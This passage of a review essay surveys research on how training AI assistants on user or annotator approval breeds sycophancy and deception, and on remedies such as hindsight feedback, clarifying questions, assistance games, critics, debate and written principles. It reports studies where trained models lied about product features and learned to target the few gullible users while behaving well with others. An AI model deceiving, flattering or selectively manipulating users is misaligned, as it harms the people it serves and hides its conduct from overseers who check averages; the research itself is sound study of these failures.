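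One of Wen and colleagues' own checks fits the criticism. When they rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary training. Rewarding correctness therefore makes a large difference, and the reward model in the reading task had no access to the truth.

These doubts apply less to the programming result, because the reward depended on running the code. Still, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model.

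They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how strong the effect is with annotators. Neither study cleanly separates users from annotators. The people who were misled were paid evaluators, but the reward model in the repaired setting had learned from Arena users' votes. The setting whose reward came from instructed evaluators had the largest rise in errors and has not been repaired.

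### Rating the shop before and after

The value of advice depends partly on what happens after a person acts on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The chatbot can see every feature of three options, but the customer has to ask about them.

In the shopping task, the customer has one absolute requirement and would like to pay as little as possible. The true utility U of the visit is:

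- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- U = −1 if the customer buys something that lacks the required feature;
- U = (lowest price of any option that meets the requirement) / (price paid) if the purchase meets it.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, and they cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77, and buying B scores −1. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it.

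A large language model, rather than a person, played the customer. It visited two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop's service it preferred. Liang and colleagues then trained smaller models on 10,000 such comparisons per task. For one model, satisfaction rose during training to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Satisfaction also rose as utility fell in the restaurant and course tasks.

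The remedy was to let the simulated customer learn how the purchase turned out before judging the service. The same model reached a true utility of +0.18 when trained this way. Its immediate satisfaction score was lower, at 0.41, presumably because the customer more often heard that a product lacked something.

The reason this helps is fairly simple. Let s be the real state of affairs, such as what the television can do, and U(s) the value of the purchase in that state. The two kinds of feedback then estimate different averages:

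immediate value = E[ U(s) ], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[ U(s) ], with s drawn from a simulator that never sees the conversation

A chatbot can raise the first average by changing what the customer believes, but it can raise the second only by getting the customer to buy something better. The simulator can therefore be somewhat inaccurate without rewarding the chatbot for lying. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot model itself as the simulator, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

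The simulation has to run for long enough, though. If rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the value left out after N steps is at most:

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the whole future can be worth up to 10. A judgment made at the end of the conversation (N = 0) can miss up to 9 of that, while one made 50 steps later misses less than 0.05. A simulation that ends when the television comes out of its box would miss a fault that appears in the second year.

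It also has to cover the right things. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one had the same feature. The customer learned that the machine met the requirement but had no way of knowing about the cheaper one. By the definition above, the purchase was worth 0.81, and training gave the chatbot no incentive to do better.

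The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret |
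|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that only asked customers for a rating at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The later ratings are like asking the woman on Sunday about her flight, after she has spent the night in either Frankfurt or Lisbon.

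The participants were real people, but they were shopping for invented products, with requirements they had been given and no money at stake. All the feedback used in training was artificial. Liang and colleagues checked it against people's judgments in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten. With so few scenarios, however, a true agreement rate of only 75% would still produce ten matches about 6% of the time.

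The result applies most directly to users who rate a service before they know how it worked out. Annotators also judge before the outcome, so they too can reward an optimistic forecast. But a developer could show annotators the full product listing, which the shopper in this experiment couldn't see, and anyone who read it would catch the lie about the television.

### When only a few users are easy to mislead

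Most users might notice a lie like that, but their low ratings may not stop a model from lying to others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in tasks such as making bookings and giving personal support. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else.

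This can happen because the formula for the trained policy adjusts the response to each prompt separately. Suppose a booking fails, and an assistant falsely confirms it 10% of the time before training. Trusting users, who make up 2% of users, give the false confirmation a score of +1. The others check their email and give it −1. An honest reply scores 0 with everyone. If users' writing reveals their group, training with β = 0.5 raises the rate of false confirmations to about 45% for trusting users and lowers it to 1.5% for the rest. The overall rate falls from 10% to about 2.4%, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the assistant had become more honest.

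The users and their gullibility were simulated, so the 2% does not estimate how many real people a model could exploit. The finding also depends on the person giving feedback revealing something about themselves in the conversation. Users routinely do this, but annotators rate conversations written by other people, so a policy gets little information about them. Carroll worked on both this study and the re-examination of Wen and colleagues, and the two are consistent if feedback from users is more dangerous than feedback from annotators.

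### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was released over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

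The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Before the release, the company ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the new version. In effect, it had measured approval carefully but had only a few people's impressions of whether that approval was deserved.

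This is the clearest evidence from a product, and it concerns users rather than annotators, but it is a company's early account of its own mistake. The update changed the use of memory and newer data as well as feedback. OpenAI published no experiment that removed these changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Do people prefer agreement when they are wrong?

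The usual explanation of sycophancy goes back to a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. It analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out a weakness in the human part of that study, where the misleading answers came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive.

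Agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The claim's validity serves as the independent standard. In validation tests, the model's judgments matched people's about 92% of the time.

They applied it to three preference datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if the request were their own. Community Alignment contains the preferences of annotators in five countries, and Chatbot Arena records users' votes. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

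| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Community Alignment (annotators) | Chatbot Arena (users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +1.5 | +8.6 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +4.1 | +14.2 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +3.3 | +19.6 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | −2.3 | +23.4 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless because the user was right. The worrying result is in the last row, where people made unsound moral claims. Arena users strongly preferred the response that backed those claims, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers.

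This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are more biased towards agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts, but it doesn't prove it. The three collections also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not vary these one at a time. Still, the size and even the direction of the effect can change with the source, so it is risky to predict user ratings from Sharma and colleagues' finding, or the reverse.

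Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a model can become more sycophantic without new feedback. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Preference data shows which response people chose, but not how they feel after a conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

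In a separate study, 200 people each discussed public policy with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the accurate version scored about 0.6 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction, 0.8 lower for respect and 0.5 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because it already agreed with people a great deal.

Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so in this task the agreeable versions did no measurable harm. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, which many people can write well enough without help.

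The main limitation, which Naveed and Fain state clearly, is that they measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where no answer key exists, so nobody in the study chose a wrong answer over a right one. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. The participants were also paid and had no problem of their own to solve, which makes them a little more like annotators than most users are. The study does still show that users can give lower ratings to a version that stays much more accurate under pressure.

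### Was the sycophancy there already?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training, and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. On three benchmarks, the models had already reached at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This suggests that approval is not the main cause of sycophancy, since sycophancy would then be expected to appear mainly during preference training.

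Yang and colleagues attribute more of the sycophancy to the stage before preference training, in which a model imitates example answers. But larger AI models that had already been through preference training wrote many of those examples, so human approval could have shaped the small models indirectly. The preferred responses in the data also leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three families, although training on them often changed little.

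Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the training stage at which sycophancy arises depends on the behaviour. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user merely objected to it afterwards. Every version with later training changed its answer more often after such an objection.

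The two studies seem to disagree about that last behaviour, since Yang and colleagues' pretrained models abandoned correct answers very often when challenged, but the studies used different challenges. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark called SycEval, whose objections escalate to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues asked only "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that the benchmark varies the timing and strength of the objection together, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is responding to.

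Both studies are evidence against the simple explanation that annotators' preferences create sycophancy in models that had none. They are much less relevant to what happened to GPT-4o, because Yang and colleagues did preference training on sets of preferred and rejected responses, whereas OpenAI trained its update by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including one from ChatGPT users' ratings.

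## What could narrow the gap?

Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o stopped the flattery but didn't give OpenAI a better way to learn what its users were after. The right remedy depends on the fault. An assistant that doesn't know about the wedding needs more information from the traveller. An annotator who can't tell good legal advice from bad needs help checking it. (Where people simply judge too early, developers can wait for the outcome or simulate it, as in the shopping experiments.)

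### Which question to ask

An assistant could ask the woman dozens of questions before booking her flight, and she would soon give up on it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much the answer should improve the result:

value of asking = E[ value of the best action after the answer ] − value of the best action now

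Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that she has to be rested on Saturday. If she does, the direct flight is worth 10 to her and the overnight trip 0. If she doesn't, the direct flight is worth 5 and the cheaper overnight trip 8. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is the direct flight, which is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 on average. If it asks, it can book whichever suits her, for an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6, which is 2.1 more than without asking.

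Now suppose she is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, and the right one adds 0.5. Asking which she wants is worth only 0.25. But the assistant is less certain about the seat than about Saturday, so if it only tried to reduce its uncertainty, it would ask about the seat first.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask useful questions about the pictures people wanted it to produce. They removed some details from very thorough image descriptions and had a model rewrite the rest as ordinary requests. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked, and sometimes ran out of patience. The reward was the share of missing details the assistant recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time.

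Every question had a right answer because there was a reference image. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains research assistants to ask clarifying questions, also treats the user's intent as complete and unchanging during the conversation. But people often have no view until someone asks, and an assistant that treats a newly formed answer as a long-held wish could stick to it too rigidly.

### A robot that knows what it was taught badly

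People also leave things out when they teach by example. Suppose someone guides a robot's arm to show it how to carry a mug of coffee. They take care to avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. A robot that treated the demonstration as equally reliable in every respect might infer that closeness to people hardly matters.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on an earlier method for detecting which features of a task the demonstrations conveyed poorly. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about the person, and assumes that an apple on the table is irrelevant. It then picks the two movements that should reveal the most about the user's preferences when compared. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about distance from people, so the two movements tend to differ in how close they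 come to a person. The robot can also explain which feature it is unsure about and ask the user to focus on it.

Standard active learning also chooses informative questions, but it starts from the uncorrected demonstrations. Across 20 simulated set-ups, correcting the starting beliefs improved the learned reward's performance over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with a stove where the demonstrations had conveyed two features badly.

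Explanations were less reliable in simulation. When only one feature was missing, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated person followed the instruction so strictly that they ignored everything else, and the robot never learned how to balance distance from people against distance from the laptop.

In a study with 12 people, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and they worked better together. Participants found the questions easier with explanations but didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

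The researchers told the participants what the robot should care about and told the robot which feature was missing. The study therefore shows that people can answer targeted questions well, but not whether the robot can find the gap in a real person's teaching. A feature missing from the robot's list altogether would never come up in a question.

### Reasons as well as choices

A comparison can have several explanations. If travellers always choose the direct flight and it is always more expensive in the training data, a reward model can fit every choice by learning that travellers like to spend money. An annotator can rule out that explanation by adding that the traveller chose the direct flight so she could sleep, provided the training method uses the reason properly.

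Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, represent a robot's behaviour as a list of numbers, φ, and the stated reason as another, ψ. They split φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The dot denotes the dot product, and ‖ψ‖ is the length of ψ. Training makes the reason part account for the preference. The stricter version also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder.

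They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour, so a reward model could get every answer right by looking at colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours. These are the results for picking up the cube:

| What the reward model learned from | Correct comparisons after the swap |
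|---|---|
| Preferences on this task | 54% |
| Preferences on two tasks | 60% |
| Preferences on two tasks, with reasons as an extra thing to predict | 62% |
| Preferences on two tasks, with the split described above | 82% |

All four had scored at least 94% before the swap. Adding reasons to the training barely helped on its own, so the gain came from how the method used them. Hwang and colleagues report improvements of up to 1.5 times, which matches the rise from 54% to 82%, but some of that came from training on a second task. Compared with the model trained on the same two tasks without reasons, the improvement was about 1.4 times. The method still scored 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. With four tasks, however, it was less accurate at judging which cube to pull, at 86% compared with 91% without reasons.

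A program generated all these preferences and reasons, and in the main cube experiments the reason was always that the cube was larger. People give less reliable reasons. An annotator who picked an answer because it was long may sincerely say they picked it because it was more accurate, and the method would then train the reward model on the wrong reason.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons of routes taken by a simulated off-road robot. Annotators chose a route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Adding a reward learned from these annotations to the ordinary task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This test added the preferences and the reasons together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

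A language model can also guess the reason for a person's actions. In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush, and a language model infers that they want to pack art supplies. When the robot later encounters modelling clay, it treats the clay like the paintbrush. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name. But the person might have wanted to pack only painting supplies, in which case the robot should leave the clay on the table. If the demonstrations don't show which aim is right, the result depends on the language model's assumptions about what people usually want.

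### Building a house without the plan

An assistant can't ask about everything, so it also has to act sensibly while it is unsure what the person wants. Assistance games give it a reason to do both, because it shares a reward with the person but only the person knows that reward at the start. For years researchers could solve only versions with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

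The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks, and they share a reward of +1 for each change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 for each that takes it further away. If the assistant is 70% sure that a wall block belongs in a certain place, putting it there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40%, the same move is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to watch what the person does next.

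Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm commonly used in RLHF, did badly. It had to learn to guess the house and to act on the guess at the same time, from a reward that also depended on what the person did. Most of its early moves were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates making predictions from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position of the house and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to estimate where each possible action would lead, and the assistant uses those estimates to pick its action. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to better predict the houses and the person's actions.

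Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of Proximal Policy Optimization | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

To get even 7.2%, the researchers had to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

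Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

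This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a fairly complex setting. It doesn't show that the approach beats RLHF, because the researchers didn't train an RLHF assistant, arguing that annotators could hardly judge single moves such as a step to the left. The experiment also left out much of the original problem, since the blueprint gave every player a complete and correct statement of the goal.

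### The simulated person behind the assistant

AssistanceZero learned by playing with simulated people, so the quality of the simulation limited how good a partner it could become. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight ways of simulating a builder. Builders that simply maximised reward finished nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Those that only imitated people made small errors that accumulated, and the best of them reached 41%. A builder that combined imitation with planning reached 75%, and this type generally produced the best assistants, while the reward-maximising builders produced the worst. The imitation data came from 18 building sessions by five people, which was enough for Minecraft but would be very little for the range of tasks people give a chatbot.

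The assistant also needs to know whether people are trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot can go wrong by assuming that they aren't. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. For shape A, the person's next block has to go on the side. For shape B, it can equally well go on the side or on top. If the robot's initial probability for A is b and it sees a block go on the side, its new probability is:

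2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.25 this is only 0.4, so the robot keeps building B. Putting the block on top would only make the robot more confident in B. A person who wants A therefore has no move that will stop it.

If a robot expects people to consider how it will read their actions, it can infer that someone who places a block on the side wants A, because someone who wanted B could have avoided confusion by building upwards. In Grice's account, listeners work out what a speaker means in much the same way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in one class of games, this kind of reasoning identifies the goal in a single step and gives an optimal solution to the whole game, which is normally too hard to compute.

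Other researchers have objected that such a robot may misread people who aren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. That is an advantage over the robot that can't be stopped, but a person who put the block on the side without thinking would still get the wrong shape.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents algorithms with which both players learn over many rounds. Their joint score is guaranteed to eventually reach at least about 63% of the best possible. But the guarantee applies when the person also follows a prescribed learning algorithm, so it too depends on how the person behaves.

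### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to apply their approach to language models but did not test the idea. Messages would replace moves, a language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Several groups have since built parts of this, though none seems to have trained a language model with AssistanceZero's combination of goal prediction and search. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), for example, simulates users and gives the state of mind behind what each user says to the teacher model that supplies the assistant's training examples.

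The closest match is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The simulated user and the judges have access to the user's goal, but the assistant must infer it from the conversation. The researchers changed only the simulated user, comparing a language model told to play a user with the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

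In a test with 283 people who wanted help with a piece of writing, the assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the original assistant, winning 50.6% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1% of comparisons against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't significantly help. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write tidy messages, while real users leave things out and rephrase confusingly. As in Minecraft, the assistant trained with a less realistic user was less helpful to real people.

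The 283 participants reported which response they preferred, which measures approval. Suh and colleagues also used a separate benchmark on which AI judges check each answer against a list of requirements. The better assistant met 61.5% of the requirements, compared with 51.1% for the original, so the improvement probably wasn't only in how appealing its answers were.

A deeper problem is that the "true" intents used in training were a language model's summaries of real conversations. If the woman had asked a chatbot for a cheap flight on Friday and never mentioned the wedding, the summary would have left it out too, and the judges would have rewarded the Frankfurt booking. This kind of training can teach an assistant to draw out what a user hasn't said yet, but not to look for purposes that never appeared in the data.

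### Help for annotators who can't check

An annotator who can't tell whether an answer is right needs help checking it, which more information about the user doesn't provide. In the tenancy example, annotators could check the law in 40% of cases and otherwise trusted the more confident answer, so the correct answer won only 36% of comparisons. Suppose an AI critic points to the relevant clause often enough that they can check 70% of cases, and they are still right in 90% of those. The correct answer then wins 63% of comparisons. With β = 0.5, the trained policy gives the correct answer about 74% of the time, up from 24%. In this example, the critic has to raise the share of checkable cases above about 56%, because below that the wrong answer wins most comparisons.

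In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested an AI model that critiques computer code. When reviewing model-written code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the critic's reviews to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, goes further by giving annotators two opposing critics. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and a person picks the winner. If one system cites a clause to claim that a tenant must give six months' notice, the other can point out that the clause covers only commercial leases. The person then has to read only that clause instead of the whole statute. The proposal assumes that defending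 a lie is harder than exposing one.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Quoting gave these judges some of the text they lacked, but debate may help less when a judge lacks the skill to follow the argument. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind used weaker AI models as judges. They reported that debate beat answering directly when the judge couldn't see the text, but that results were mixed on other tasks.

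The main danger is that the helper makes the same mistake as the system it is checking. Suppose the critic and the model that writes the tenancy advice both learned the notice period from the same out-of-date web page. The critic will approve the wrong answer, and annotators who might have looked up the notice period may not bother. If they trust the critic completely on this point, they will never choose the correct answer over the wrong one. The annotators will also agree with each other more, which a developer could easily mistake for better data. Two debaters built from one model can share a false belief in the same way, and then neither will challenge it.

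Using a critic from a different company or with different training data would reduce this risk, though models trained on much the same internet text will still share some errors. Developers can measure the problem by having specialists with plenty of time check a random sample of answers, including ones the critic approved.

### Written principles and their readers

Sometimes annotators could judge an answer well if they knew what the developer meant by "helpful". Developers can write this down, and two of the largest have published long documents that include guidance on how to interpret a request.

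In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes what a person immediately wants from their deeper goals and from the standards they take for granted. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, but it needn't fix them. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing and respect their right to make their own decisions.

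In the 2025 revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks models to consider both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the inconvenience of asking. For many tasks, OpenAI prefers that the model attempt the task and state its assumptions rather than immediately ask a question. The document is organised more around whose instructions take priority, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers', then users'. Anthropic puts more emphasis on judging what would really help the person.

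With either approach, an assistant would probably mention the night in Frankfurt airport before paying for the ticket. Flights are expensive to cancel, so even a model that usually acts before asking has good reason to check. But the assistant couldn't learn about the wedding from either document, and a model that understands the principle perfectly may still guess wrong about the facts.

Each case also requires a judgment about what counts as "too literally." During training, an AI judge with access to the document may make it, and afterwards the model talking to the user does. Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the constitution most coherent, given the text, the company's explanations and its broader intentions. So where the constitution's wording is unclear, the company's intentions carry more weight than the user's.

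The three psychiatrists who shared a rubric still disagreed about what it required. A single AI judge would avoid such disagreements by applying one interpretation everywhere, whether or not most people would accept it. Developers could give the same difficult cases to several judges, including people who had no part in writing the document, and rewrite the passages that the judges interpret differently. That would make the text clearer, but the developers would still choose which interpretation it expresses.

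## Is intent the right target?

Even if a developer could make a written principle perfectly clear, they would still have to decide what it should require. The remedies so far mostly assume that an assistant should do what its user intends. Some researchers defend that target, while others would replace it with what the user would want if better informed, or with the standards of the job the assistant is doing.

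### Motive without competence

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls a system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, which he called "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted and was only wrong about the fruit.

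By this test, an assistant is aligned if it books the night in Frankfurt because it thinks the woman would choose that. An assistant that books the direct flight to earn a bigger commission is not aligned, although she gets the flight she needed.

Christiano separates motive from competence because he thinks bad motives are the more urgent problem and probably need different techniques. A well-meaning assistant will try to find out what its operator wants, weighing how much the decision matters against how annoying a question would be. It may misjudge what the operator wants or when to ask, but it will become more useful as it learns more, whereas a system with the wrong motive would only get better at pursuing something else.

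Christiano acknowledges that the definition is imprecise. It isn't clear what counts as a motive in an AI system. He argues that it isn't necessarily whatever the system's developers trained it to maximise, since people don't try to maximise reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it. He finds "what the operator wants" even harder to define, and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

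Suppose a machine aims to give the man at the kiosk whatever he wants, but it assumes he wants whatever he buys and keeps him supplied with cigarettes for thirty years. Strictly by the definition, the machine is aligned but badly informed. The definition therefore treats much of the gap between expressed preferences and intentions as a failure of knowledge. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it doesn't make the gap less worrying. An outsider could hardly tell this machine from one built to sell cigarettes, and a machine that is confident in a wrong model of a person may never ask the question that would correct it.

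### Operators who want the wrong thing

An operator may also intend harm. If a man asks for the address of a former partner who has moved to get away from him, an assistant that only tries to do what he wants will look for it. Edelman and colleagues make the same objection about organisations. A recommender system can serve its company's aim of keeping people on the site while trapping them in compulsive scrolling, and a trading program could follow the letter of financial rules while exploiting the gaps in them. An operator's intention can also be foolish without being malicious, as when a retired man wants to put his whole pension into his cousin's restaurant.

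Christiano deliberately limits the alignment problem to getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and leaves working out which thing is right as a separate problem. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible.

A better defence than calling this somebody else's problem is that the operator need not be the user. If the operator is a developer who wants an assistant that protects people in hiding, an intent-aligned assistant will refuse a user's request to find the address. Every rival target depends on intent alignment in this sense, because a developer's chosen standard has no effect unless the system tries to follow it. But the assistant's behaviour then depends on the developer's intentions, which may be no better than the user's.

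### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

In this case, the informed preference and the intention agree, since Fred meant to get the diamond. They differ in a harder case, where Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Idealising preferences therefore rules out harmful intentions, at least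 when the person would come to reject them. It does not protect against someone who would still want to kill however long they reflected.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to everyone. Yudkowsky describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were, having grown up further together. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want under those conditions and act where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

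- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.
- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying all of it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, an early version of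 the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

### Which better-informed self?

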